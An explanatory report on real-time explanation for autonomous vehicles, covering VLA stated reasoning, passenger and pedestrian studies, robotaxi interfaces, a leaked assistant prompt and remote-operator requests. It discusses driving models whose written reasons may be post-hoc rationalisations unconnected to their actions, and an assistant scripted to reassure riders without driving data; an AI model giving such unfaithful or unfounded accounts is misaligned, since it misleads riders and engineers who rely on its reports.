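# Real-time explanation for autonomous vehicles: who needs it, how fast it must come and how its fidelity is measured

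## How an autonomous vehicle decides and what counts as an explanation

An autonomous vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least under stated conditions, such as on a motorway or within one mapped city. This covers Levels 4 and 5 on SAE International's six-level scale of driving automation, and Level 3 while the system is driving and a person stands ready to take over. Neural networks now do much of this work, turning inputs into outputs through millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Research on explanation tries to give passengers, engineers and crash investigators a usable account of why the vehicle braked, swerved or stopped.

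The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as intelligible information presented as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. This includes a coloured overlay on a camera image as well as a spoken sentence. Most of the difficulty arises because the definition also includes reasons on which the software never acted.

### From the sensors to the brakes

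In an ordinary case of braking, a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) down a street lined with parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van about 30 m ahead, and the car slows.

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides the driving software into perception, planning and prediction, and control. The perception model turns sensor data into detected objects, lanes and signals. Here it detects a stationary van and, once enough of the person is visible, a pedestrian, whose position and velocity it estimates. A localisation step determines the car's position on the road. The prediction step then estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds, and the pedestrian's likely path crosses the car's lane.

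The planner chooses the path and speed for those same few seconds. Kuznietsov and colleagues split planning into three layers: mission planning picks the route, behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre (here, yielding), and motion planning computes a trajectory, the car's planned positions over the next few seconds. If the motion planner chooses a steady deceleration of 4 m/s², the car would stop after about 3.5 seconds and 24 m, ignoring delays, some 6 m short of the pedestrian. Control turns the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects for any drift from the plan.

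An explanation of the braking can cover any of these stages. "A person appeared" concerns perception, "the person was about to enter the lane" concerns prediction, and "the gap would have been too small" concerns planning. All three can be correct at once, so an engineer looking for a fault needs to know which stage an explanation covers.

### Modular systems, end-to-end models and driving VLAs

A modular system keeps these stages separate, so an engineer can inspect what passes between them. If the object list contains no pedestrian when the planner brakes, a pedestrian did not cause the planner to brake. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that this separation makes errors easier to trace, although a neural network inside any one stage remains opaque.

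An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules with a single network that maps sensor data to motion, though control often remains separate. Developers can then train the whole network jointly instead of tuning hand-made interfaces. This makes decisions harder to explain because there may be no object list to consult.

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. NVIDIA described one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion go in. A language model writes a short reason, and a second network, the action expert, produces 64 future points at ten per second, a little over six seconds of driving. The action expert works in acceleration and curvature, which simple equations of motion convert into positions. On a straight road, with steps of 0.1 s, those equations reduce to:

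- new speed = old speed + acceleration × 0.1
- distance moved = average of old and new speed × 0.1

At −4 m/s² the first step takes the car from 13.9 to 13.5 m/s and moves it 1.37 m.

A driving VLA's stated reasoning is the text it produces as the reason for its action. In the example, it might read "Yield to the pedestrian emerging from behind the parked van". This text comes before the trajectory but does not necessarily cause it. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the reasoning as the cause, correctly reflected in the trajectory that follows.

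The architecture allows that but does not guarantee it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert uses the stored internal state of the matching layer of the language model, which covers the images, the motion history and the prompt as well as the written reason. The action expert could therefore get information about the pedestrian from the sentence or directly from the images, or it could respond to something in the images that the sentence never mentions. The basic training objectives do not prevent it from bypassing the sentence, since one trains the language model to reproduce a reference reason and the other trains the action expert to reproduce a reference action. *Alpamayo-R1* adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between text and trajectory. That should help, but the two can agree because both derive from the same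 images, even if neither depends on the other.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents a smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, that writes reasoning only when needed, to save computation in routine driving. If a passenger asks about an unremarkable slowdown, the model may have written no reasoning for it.

Commercial use of these models is at an early stage. NVIDIA reports urban road tests of Alpamayo-R1. The Swedish self-driving truck company Einride plans to start by running Alpamayo in "shadow mode", alongside its existing software but without controlling the truck, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*. A live road evaluation is due in the second half of 2027.

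### Four explanations of the same braking

A saliency map is an image overlay that scores how much each region contributed to an output. For the braking, it might show a bright patch over the pedestrian's legs and the front edge of the van. This shows an engineer where to look and can reveal an absurd result, such as a patch on an advertising hoarding. The map doesn't show what the network identified the patch as or why that called for braking. Even the location can mislead, because importance is not causation. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that changing a supposedly important feature often leaves the output unchanged. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes how Kim and Canny addressed this problem by taking the image regions that a steering network attended to and adding a filter to find which of them actually affected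 the steering. Such maps also often carry too little meaning for non-experts to interpret, according to an earlier survey cited in *Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2025).

An explanation can instead state the rule that the planner applied, such as "clearance too small". The planner predicts the gap between the car and an object, and brakes if the gap is below a minimum. The rule doesn't identify the object or show whether the object was real or the prediction sound. If the planner's code contains the comparison, an engineer can read the rule there. A neural planner may not contain it, in which case someone has to approximate the rule with a surrogate explainer, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs and derives the explanation from the simple model.

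A counterfactual describes what would have happened if something had been different, such as "without the pedestrian it would have kept its speed". For driving, Atakishiyev and colleagues ask how to modify the scene so that the vehicle keeps going instead of stopping. An engineer can check the claim about the pedestrian by removing the pedestrian and running the software again. In a modular system, this means deleting one entry from the object list. In an end-to-end model, it means painting the person out of several camera images, and the retouching may itself change the network's output. A counterfactual that passes the check shows that the braking depended on the pedestrian, but it does not explain the mechanism. It also identifies only one of many changes that might have had the same effect, such as moving the pedestrian a metre further back.

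An explanation can also be a sentence, such as "Slowing for a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van." It names the object, the action and the link between them, and almost anyone can follow it. It omits how confident the perception model was and which other trajectories the planner considered. Some sentences also fail to explain the decision. *Alpamayo-R1* lists faults in existing datasets of driving reasons, where annotations advise caution without naming a decision, cite "sunny weather" or "wide roads" as causes, or refer to events that happen later in the video than the decision they are meant to explain. To fix this, NVIDIA used a closed list of driving decisions, allowed at most one for speed and one for lateral movement per clip, and accepted only evidence from before the decision.

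None of these four would satisfy a passenger who asks why the car did not steer round the pedestrian. Omeiza and colleagues class that as a "why not" question, separate from "why", "what if" and the purely descriptive "what are you doing?". Answering it requires some record of the rejected alternative and the reasons against it.

### Where an explanation comes from

A post-hoc explainer explains a finished model's outputs without changing the model. Saliency methods, surrogate explainers and the delete-and-rerun check usually work this way. Kuznietsov and colleagues contrast them with "ante-hoc" methods, which draw the explanation directly from information represented in the decision process. They limit the term to systems that are at least partly symbolic, such as those using rules or decision trees, and consider ante-hoc methods generally more trustworthy than post-hoc ones.

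Stated reasoning fits neither class well. The driving model itself produces it before the trajectory, so it is not post-hoc in the usual sense. But the text is another output of a neural network, not a record of the network's calculation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers covering 171 papers, calls this danger post-hoc rationalisation, meaning text that looks like reasoning although a separate planner or action head produced the action. So the fact that an explanation came from the driving model is weak evidence that it is correct.

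### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the explained model computed. Much of the literature calls it faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it has fidelity.

The two come apart as soon as the street gets a little busier. Add a vehicle ahead of the car, and let it slow just as the pedestrian steps out. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner works out the deceleration that each object calls for and applies the larger of the two. Three different computations then produce exactly the same braking (all figures in m/s²):

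| What the planner responded to | Called for by pedestrian | Called for by vehicle ahead | Braking | Braking with pedestrian deleted | Braking with vehicle ahead deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Vehicle ahead only | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The explanation "Slowing for a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van" sounds right to a passenger who can see the pedestrian and the van and feel the car slowing. But if the perception model missed the pedestrian and the car slowed only for the vehicle ahead, the explanation gives the wrong reason. An engineer who believed it would conclude that the car can handle people emerging from behind vans, even though it might not brake for them if there were no vehicle ahead.

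In the last row, deleting either object alone changes nothing, so someone who tests one object at a time could conclude that neither mattered. The engineer has to delete both, or read the two values inside the planner if the software exposes them.

Several sources make the same distinction in different terms. The labelling scheme in *Alpamayo-R1* separates following a lead vehicle from yielding to a pedestrian because the two can look alike from outside. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in driving VLAs, distinguishes "dormant" scene elements, which are visible but do not affect the driving, from "active" ones, which do. If the vehicle ahead is the only cause of the slowing, the pedestrian is dormant. Kuznietsov and colleagues separate explaining a decision from justifying it, since one can show that an output was good without showing how the system computed it. In all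 three rows, slowing was a good decision and the pedestrian justifies it.

Tang and colleagues distinguish grounding, where the reasoning reflects the scene correctly, from action-faithfulness, where the action relies on that reasoning. A planner can act without using a well-grounded sentence, or act on a mistaken one. If the perception model mistook a picture painted on the side of the van for a person, then "slowing for the person on the van" has high fidelity, even though it sounds ridiculous. A passenger would probably find it worrying, but an engineer could use it to identify the fault.

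### Audiences and the order of work

Published surveys group the people who receive explanations differently. Omeiza and colleagues use three classes: end-users (including passengers, pedestrians and other road users), developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers (including accident investigators). These classes leave out the remote operator, a person away from the vehicle who advises it or, in some systems, drives it. Atakishiyev and colleagues use four groups, adding car company executives. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, instead sort the explanations into user-centric and technical-centric, and find it still unclear how existing methods will meet the needs of drivers, passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. For design, the question each person needs answered is a better guide than the group they belong to. A passenger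 may only want to know whether the car is behaving normally, while an investigator needs to know whether and when the perception model detected the pedestrian.

That is why the work starts with what each audience needs. The need sets the time limit, since an explanation meant to help someone act during the braking has seconds at most, while a crash report can take weeks. The time limit then narrows the choice of method. Researchers can measure fidelity only after they have chosen a method, and they should measure it before any trial with passengers or operators. An earlier trial could show that people understand and trust an explanation without showing whether their trust is justified.

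## Finding out what passengers and other road users need

A design team can find out what people need before it builds an explanation system. The team lists the situations that surprise people, works out what question each person has then, and decides what kind of message would answer it. A status message describes what the car is doing or will do next, such as "stopping" or "four minutes to your destination". An explanation adds a reason. Status messages are easier to get right because the software holds the car's speed and planned path as numbers, while a reason can sound right and still be wrong, so it makes sense to give a reason only where a status message would not answer the person's question.

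### Listing the surprises

Most of the needs listed for the inside of the car come from riders. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco and other American cities, looked for what its design lead Ryan Powell called "look up moments", when a rider becomes curious about what is happening. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from the first months of Waymo's paid service, Powell said there were more of these moments than he had expected. Some arose because the cars drove more cautiously than people do and riders misread the caution.

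Complaints and comments point to further needs. Waymo invites riders to write in about double-parked cars, unprotected turns (turns across oncoming traffic that no signal is holding back) and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo (2021) mentioned routing and the car's interactions with other road users among the common questions from its Phoenix riders.

This feedback largely misses people outside the car. Someone who hesitates at a kerb and then walks on has little reason to contact the company, so the team has to watch crossings and ask people there. A journalist's experience suggests what they might say. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises the account of Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post*, who would step onto a marked crossing near his home in San Francisco, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it would stop.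 He recorded more than a dozen that did not. His record of a single street can't establish a failure rate, but he plainly wanted to know what the car would do next, not why.

### The passenger and the pedestrian in the running example

When the pedestrian steps out from behind the parked van, the car brakes and stops about 6 m short. Suppose the passenger is in the back and can't see the pedestrian because the front seat and the van are in the way. They feel the car slow suddenly but can't see why. The message "Braking for a pedestrian" would tell them the reason, while "Braking" would only tell them what they can already feel.

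The pedestrian has to decide whether to go on, stand still or step back. After one second of braking, the car is 18 m away and still doing about 36 km/h, so it may not yet look as if it will stop. Explaining why the car is braking would not help at that point, because the pedestrian already knows they are in the road.

The questions change as the event goes on. A first version of the team's list might look like this, for interviews to correct:

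| Moment | Passenger's question | What would answer it | Pedestrian's question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | What happened? | Explanation: a pedestrian ahead | Will it stop? | Visible slowing, perhaps a status signal |
| Car stands still | Why are we waiting? | Explanation: the pedestrian is still crossing | Will it stay there? | Status: waiting |
| Car is about to move | Are we going now? | Status: setting off | Is it about to move? | Status: setting off |
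| Afterwards | Why didn't it steer round? | Explanation, with a record of the rejected path | Why did it come so close? | An answer from the company |

A passenger who saw the pedestrian step out might not need a message. To check an entry, the team can show people the status message alone and ask what they still want to know. If most have no further questions, the vehicle can leave out the reason until someone asks for it. The section on time limits covers how soon each message must arrive.

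### What people want an explanation to contain

The best-known experiment on the content of explanations, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), tested drivers rather than passengers. In a simulator at Stanford University, 64 students aged 18 to 27 with driving licences each drove a 12 km course for about half an hour, sitting in the front half of a Ford Mustang facing three projection screens. The students controlled the car, but it braked automatically when a collision was imminent. Depending on the group, a voice announced what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") or nothing.

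Students who heard the reason accepted the system more readily. They scored it 24.3 on average, against 21.4 for those who heard no reason, on an index combining ratings of the car as intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. Only one of six driving measures showed a significant effect. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that the announcement alone encouraged drivers to leave control to the car.

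The paper also reports that the combined message made drivers feel worse, but under its own scoring rule the printed averages indicate the opposite, so designers should not rely on that finding. The result on road edges does not apply to robotaxis either, because their passengers do not steer. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues likewise distinguish drivers who may have to take over, who need information for safety, from passengers in fully automated vehicles, who need it mainly for comfort and trust. For robotaxi designers, the experiment provides modest evidence that people prefer hearing the cause to hearing the action.

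People do not always want to know why the vehicle acted. Shen and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, found that people tended to agree on the need for an explanation in near-crashes and emergencies, but agreed less about ordinary driving. Whether people wanted one also varied with personal attributes, such as an aggressive driving style. An explanation would be more clearly needed when the vehicle brakes for the pedestrian than when it makes a routine stop at a red light.

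A larger comparison of wording comes from a doctoral thesis at Oxford. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, recruited 101 adults in the United Kingdom through an online platform and asked them to imagine riding in the blue car in a series of still drawings. They went through 24 scenarios, covering normal driving, near-misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. Everyone saw the same drawings, but each of four groups read a different type of caption:

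- "Why" captions gave the circumstance and the rule behind an action.
- "Why not" captions explained why the car had not done something else.
- "What if" captions described the outcome of a possible action.
- "What" captions were meant to state the action without a reason.

The participants then took a 30-question quiz on new drawings without captions. They had to predict the car's next action, say who had broken a rule, or pick the statement that best fitted the scene. Each question had four options, so guessing would earn about 7.5 points. They also rated how good the explanations were.

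| Caption | Participants | Mean quiz score (out of 30) | Mean rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

People learned most from "why not" captions but liked "why" captions best. Individuals' ratings were only weakly related to their quiz scores, and the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. A team that only asks people which explanation they prefer may therefore choose one that teaches them less.

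Over the whole quiz, "why not" captions had a reliable advantage over "what" and "what if" captions, but Omeiza reports none over "why". The advantage was clearest in emergencies and in questions about who had broken a rule. In near-misses, the category closest to the running example, the type of caption made no significant difference.

The captions also differed in content as well as form. In near-misses and collisions, the "why not" template emphatically stated the relevant road rule, and after a collision it added a defence of the car's conduct. The "why" template mentioned the rule only by naming the offence. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra teaching, since the quiz tested the rules. Most people would also take one sample "what" caption, "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle", as giving a reason for stopping. A cleaner experiment would give every group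 the same facts and change only how the caption arranged them.

Neither experiment put anyone in a moving autonomous vehicle. The Stanford simulator played a braking sound because the students could not feel the car slow down. Omeiza's participants looked at drawings, so they experienced no motion or danger and had no one else in the car. The researchers wrote every caption by hand, so the explanations never contained a perception error. Omeiza also excluded people with language or reading disorders, who may need a different kind of message. Both studies are useful for choosing which wordings to try first, but they cannot show what a frightened passenger takes in during three and a half seconds of hard braking.

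In the running example, a short "why" message such as "Braking for a pedestrian" is the sensible starting point. It is quick to hear, and people in both studies favoured this kind of reason. A passenger who asks can also get a "why not" explanation of why the car didn't steer round the pedestrian, but this takes longer and can wait until the car has stopped.

### Signals for people outside the vehicle

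Human drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a nod or a wave. Companies have tried to replace these with lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car, which researchers call external human-machine interfaces. The evidence that pedestrians need them is mixed. In a review of earlier work, Omeiza cites studies by Clamann and colleagues (2017) and Lee and colleagues (2021) suggesting that pedestrians are more likely to use the vehicle's movement than an explicit display when they decide whether to cross.

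Several experiments tested this by hiding the driver of an ordinary car so that it appeared to have nobody at the wheel. In a 2019 experiment by Moore, Currano and colleagues, the car gave no special signal, and every pedestrian still crossed in front of it. Some were surprised by the empty seat, and others did not notice it. A second study by Moore's group found little hesitation. In Europe, however, Li and colleagues (2020) found that people behaved differently towards such a car, so the result may depend on local habits.

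Displays can still change what people do. Faas and colleagues (2021) showed participants videos of repeated encounters with autonomous vehicles, some of which displayed their status and intention. Participants began to cross sooner after a vehicle yielded if it had a display. Crossing sooner is an improvement only if the vehicle is going to wait, and people watching a video are in no danger if they misjudge that. According to Omeiza, the study also found that showing status could lead pedestrians to trust a vehicle too much, and that displays should therefore also show what the vehicle intends to do.

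Together, these studies suggest designing the braking before any display. If a car slows early and visibly, pedestrians can mostly tell what it will do without a signal. A signal is more useful when the car's movement is ambiguous, such as when it has stopped and the pedestrian can't tell whether it is about to set off again.

A roof display can also be seen by people its message isn't meant for. Suppose the car has stopped for the pedestrian by the van and shows a symbol meaning "yielding". A second pedestrian further down the street may take it as an invitation to cross, even though the car is about to accelerate. A cyclist overtaking on the other side may think the car is giving way to them. A message such as "Stopping" can reduce the problem because it describes the car's own action and is true for every reader. "Cross now" may be safe for only one reader, and perhaps not even for that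 one if a car is coming the other way. These examples are inferred from the layout of a street. Measuring how often people are misled would take trials with two or more road users facing the same vehicle.

In 2023, Waymo introduced separate signals for two of these audiences. According to TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*, moving grey and white rectangles on the roof display mean that the car intends to yield to pedestrians, and a yellow figure means that someone is crossing. The rectangles are for pedestrians in front of the car, while the yellow figure explains the stop to drivers behind it, who may be unable to see the reason. But everyone can see the roof, and pedestrians have to learn what the rectangles mean.

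What road users learn from one company's signals may not help them with another's. In 2018, Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* reported no industry standard for such signals. Ford was testing a screen above the windscreen that blinked in various ways, while the start-up Drive.ai displayed English text on the sides of its vehicles. Ordinary lights avoid the problem because people already know them. Amazon, which owns the robotaxi company Zoox, says Zoox's vehicles use turn signals and brake lights to show other drivers what the vehicle will do next.

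Zoox's vehicle can reverse its direction of travel without turning round (*Rider Manual*, 2025), and its box-like shape gives little indication of which end is the front. Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* reports that the company has changed the colours of the reflectors to distinguish front from rear more clearly. It has also added two-way audio at the door, so first responders can ask Zoox's support staff questions that a fixed display didn't anticipate.

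Cyclists and people with reduced mobility need separate studies. Omeiza's review describes a virtual-reality study by Hou and colleagues (2020) in which displays made cyclists more confident when merging into a lane. In a design study by Asha and colleagues (2020) on pedestrians with reduced mobility, visual cues were the most important element, and street infrastructure was the most important place to put them. A signal on the street would be in a fixed place, whichever company's car was approaching. Wheelchairs might also need an interface, and current models would have to be altered to carry one.

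A single hazard, such as an opening car door, can call for different messages to passengers and other road users. Waymo (2023) described roof icons that show when a rider is getting in or out, so that cyclists and others nearby know that a door might open. Inside the car, Waymo warns the rider, on screen and by sound, that a cyclist is approaching.

### What robotaxi services tell riders now

Most of what riders see is status information. Zoox (2025) shows the arrival time, location and route on a touchscreen. According to a set of slides by Waymo (2024), the passenger screen shows the route and what the driving software detects.

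Waymo has also given riders reasons for what the car does. In the first version of its service, the lower part of the screen showed what Powell called a "status layer", which also contained explanations by the definitions used here. It told riders exactly why the car had stopped, or that it was waiting for pedestrians to clear before a turn. The car used sound more rarely, for events such as sudden braking for something the passenger could not see, as in the running example. Riders with impaired vision could turn on more voice feedback, including an announcement when the car crossed certain intersections.

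Waymo adapted the picture of the street on that screen for riders, so it did not show the perception model's output directly. Waymo drew pedestrians and cyclists from the actual points measured by lidar, a sensor that scans with laser light, because riders liked to see arms and legs moving. It tried the same with other vehicles, but they looked half-finished because the laser reached only the sides facing the car. The designers worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, so they replaced the points with flat blue rectangles. The rectangles are reasonable for a passenger who wants to know whether the car has noticed a van. They also make the display more plausible by hiding how little of the van the lidar measured, so an engineer or investigator should not treat the passenger's screen as evidence of what the sensors detected.

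Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced new screens for the Ojai, a vehicle designed for ride-hailing. Different seats can show different information, and a Calm Mode dims the screen and shows very little trip information. The announcement doesn't mention messages explaining why the car stops. A passenger in Calm Mode might still want an explanation after hard braking, so a designer would have to decide which events can interrupt the mode. Many riders will not see these screens yet, because the Ojai is just starting to join Waymo's fleet of Jaguar I-PACE cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

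Waymo relies on support staff for the most serious surprises. If the car pulls over or stops in the road because its software rates that as the safest option, the company tells riders to keep their seat belts on and contact the staff.

### An assistant told not to discuss the driving

The Ojai also has a voice assistant based on Gemini, Google's conversational AI model. A rider who feels the car brake might ask it why. Press reports in December 2025, including one by Dataconomy (2025) and The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook*, described the instructions for an unreleased version of this assistant. These reports all relied on Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, which published text found in the code of Waymo's app.

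The text contains a rule for when a rider questions or complains about the driving. The assistant may not give or guess at a reason for what the car is doing, or say whether the car made a mistake. It must decline politely, offer general reassurance about safety and direct any complaint to the app. A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was always trying out features and that some might never reach riders. Wong found the text seven months before the July 2026 launch, so the released assistant may follow different instructions.

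Such a rule makes sense if the assistant has no information about the driving. Waymo says that the released version works independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. If a rider asked why the car braked, the assistant could only guess. "For a pedestrian" would be right often enough for riders to believe it, and they could not tell when it was wrong. After a collision, a confident guess from the company's own assistant could also mislead a rider who later had to describe what happened.

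The argument against the rule is that it withholds an answer when people most want one. Omeiza and colleagues argue that passengers should be able to ask for an understandable explanation of an undesired action as soon as it occurs. Waymo's early screens gave such explanations. A feedback form does not help a rider who is still in the car and wants to know whether it is safe to stay there.

The reassurance is harder to defend than the silence. When a nervous rider remarks "That seems close", the reply in the text published by Wong is that the driving system sees all around the vehicle and is designed to keep a safe distance from everything it sees. An assistant without driving data can't know whether the system has detected the object that worried the rider. If the perception model missed a pedestrian and the car slowed only for a vehicle ahead, the assistant would still tell the rider that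 the system sees all around the vehicle.

A narrower rule would let the assistant repeat a reason that the driving system supplied, such as "Stopped for a pedestrian". If it had no such reason, it would say that it doesn't know and offer to call support instead of guessing. Its answers would be as reliable as the reasons it received, so Waymo would have to measure the fidelity of those reasons before letting the assistant read them aloud.

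## Finding out what remote operators and developers need

A remote operator usually knows nothing about a scene until a vehicle requests help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, about one for every 43, and they do not watch particular cars. Each request comes from a vehicle that has stopped or is uncertain, and the agent has seconds to understand the street and answer. A developer studying the same event the next day has a recording and can take hours. Both need to know what the software computed, but the same explanation will rarely suit both.

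### What a request for help must carry

In the running example, a remote operator could not have helped with the braking, which was over in about 3.5 seconds. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all seven replies, including Aurora (2026), describe how such help works. In its letter, Waymo gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds" and explains that the requests are not meant for avoiding collisions.

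An operator could be useful once the car has stopped. Suppose that the pedestrian has crossed, but someone has opened the van's rear doors into the lane. The car can get past only by crossing the centre line, and another car is coming the other way. A complete request would carry four things:

| What the request carries | In the example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the perception model detected | Van with open doors, oncoming car 90 m away | The operator assumes that the software has detected something it missed |
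| What the software is unsure of | Whether the van is about to move off | The operator answers a different question |
| The options it proposes | Wait, or pull out across the centre line | The operator doesn't know what "yes" will make the car do |
| How old the picture is | 0.15 seconds | The operator approves a gap that has closed |

Waymo (2024) describes agents who can view live video from the exterior cameras alongside a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the request. Having both views helps because an object in the video but not in the 3D picture may be one the perception model missed. Zoox told Markey that its staff can see and hear what the driving system does, and can also see its planned next action.

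Motional's vehicles send a remote agent the context and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's vehicles mostly send questions, such as which lane an unusual pattern of traffic cones is meant to close. An agent can answer such a narrow question quickly, but the question may not show what depends on the answer.

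A case in Austin, Texas, illustrates the danger. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

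The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account does not describe what was on the agent's screen. The picture may have been old, the lights may have been hard to make out, or the agent may have made a mistake. Even so, the request could have been better designed. The agent was asked a factual question, and the answer set the car moving. A better request would have included a close-up of the lights and stop arms and a note that answering "No" would send the car past the bus.

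All seven companies told Markey that their software would disregard dangerous advice. That safeguard works best when the software has its own evidence against the advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. In Austin, the agent answered a question that the software was unsure about, so the software may have had little evidence against the answer.

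### How delay changes the right answer

A remote operator's answer is based on the street as it was when the car sent the image. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the operator the effect the delay will have. It divides decision delay into the time the operator takes to look, understand and reply, and the time the network takes to transmit the request and the answer.

For the car waiting behind the van, suppose the network takes 0.15 seconds each way and the operator takes 5 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 74 m in those 5.3 seconds, only 4 m of it because of the network. By the time the answer takes effect, the 90 m gap in the picture has shrunk to 16 m, and it is wrong to pull out even if that may have been right when the car sent the question.

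LAVQA treats an action as safe only if it is likely to be safe at that later moment. If *t* is the time of the picture and *τ* is the total delay, the safety of an action *a* is:

S(*a*, *τ*) = probability that the car and the obstacles do not overlap at time *t* + *τ*

The action passes if S is greater than 1 − *λ*, where *λ* is the collision risk the designer will tolerate. To show this to the operator, the system predicts where the nearest moving obstacle could be after the delay and divides an overhead view into small squares. It then colours each square by the highest probability of a collision if the car were there at that time. As the delay grows, the red areas spread or shift, and the operator can see the safe space shrink.

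Xie and colleagues tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100 trials for each combination of manoeuvre, delay and method. Both methods used a simulated operator, who held the car back if the apparent collision risk was above 0.3. In the baseline, the operator judged the scene as if the answer would take effect at once. These are the collision rates:

| Manoeuvre | Method | 200 ms delay | 300 ms delay | 400 ms delay |
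|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merge | LAVQA | 16.0% | 37.0% | 66.0% |
| Right turn | Baseline | 80.8% | 82.8% | 97.3% |
| Right turn | LAVQA | 9.0% | 34.0% | 72.8% |
| Left turn | Baseline | 46.0% | 49.0% | 53.8% |
| Left turn | LAVQA | 12.0% | 16.3% | 37.1% |

The paper may have swapped the first two left-turn baselines, since the reductions printed beside them are correct only if the two values trade places. Its headline result, an almost ninefold reduction, comes from right turns at 200 ms and is the best of the nine comparisons. At 400 ms, the reduction is at most 1.5-fold.

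No real person looked at the coloured map, so the experiment can't show whether operators would understand it or answer better with it. The experiment does support including the picture's age, and its consequences, in the request. But even 400 ms is far shorter than the seconds that Waymo reports for a complete exchange, and with a delay of several seconds the map might be red almost everywhere near moving traffic. It would then be better to ask only questions whose answers will still be true, such as whether the van is parked, and leave the timing of the manoeuvre to the car.

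A single figure for network delay can also mislead a designer. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Motional reported a delay of about 300 ms from the vehicle to the agent but only 80 ms in the other direction. The first delay makes the agent's picture out of date. A timestamp on each picture would show the agent how old that picture is, which a fleet-wide average can't do.

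### Whether remote staff advise or drive

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their remote staff only advise the vehicles. Aurora's specialists give its driverless trucks information or suggestions, and a truck that gets no reply should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but have no access to its controls.

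Tesla is the exception because its operators, who normally advise, may take direct control as a last resort when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less. They may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, took the same position as the six at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) quotes him as saying that the staff "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles". Waymo also reported that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025, including whether the work counted as assistance or driving. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

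Koopman disputes the distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. The car in Austin moved on after one word from the remote agent, who never touched the controls.

The design of a request to a remote operator should depend more on what the answer can cause than on the operator's job title. An operator who steers needs a continuous, nearly live view, while one who approves a plan can work from a slightly older picture but needs to see the plan and what it depends on. Either can send a car into danger if the picture leaves out a person standing beside it.

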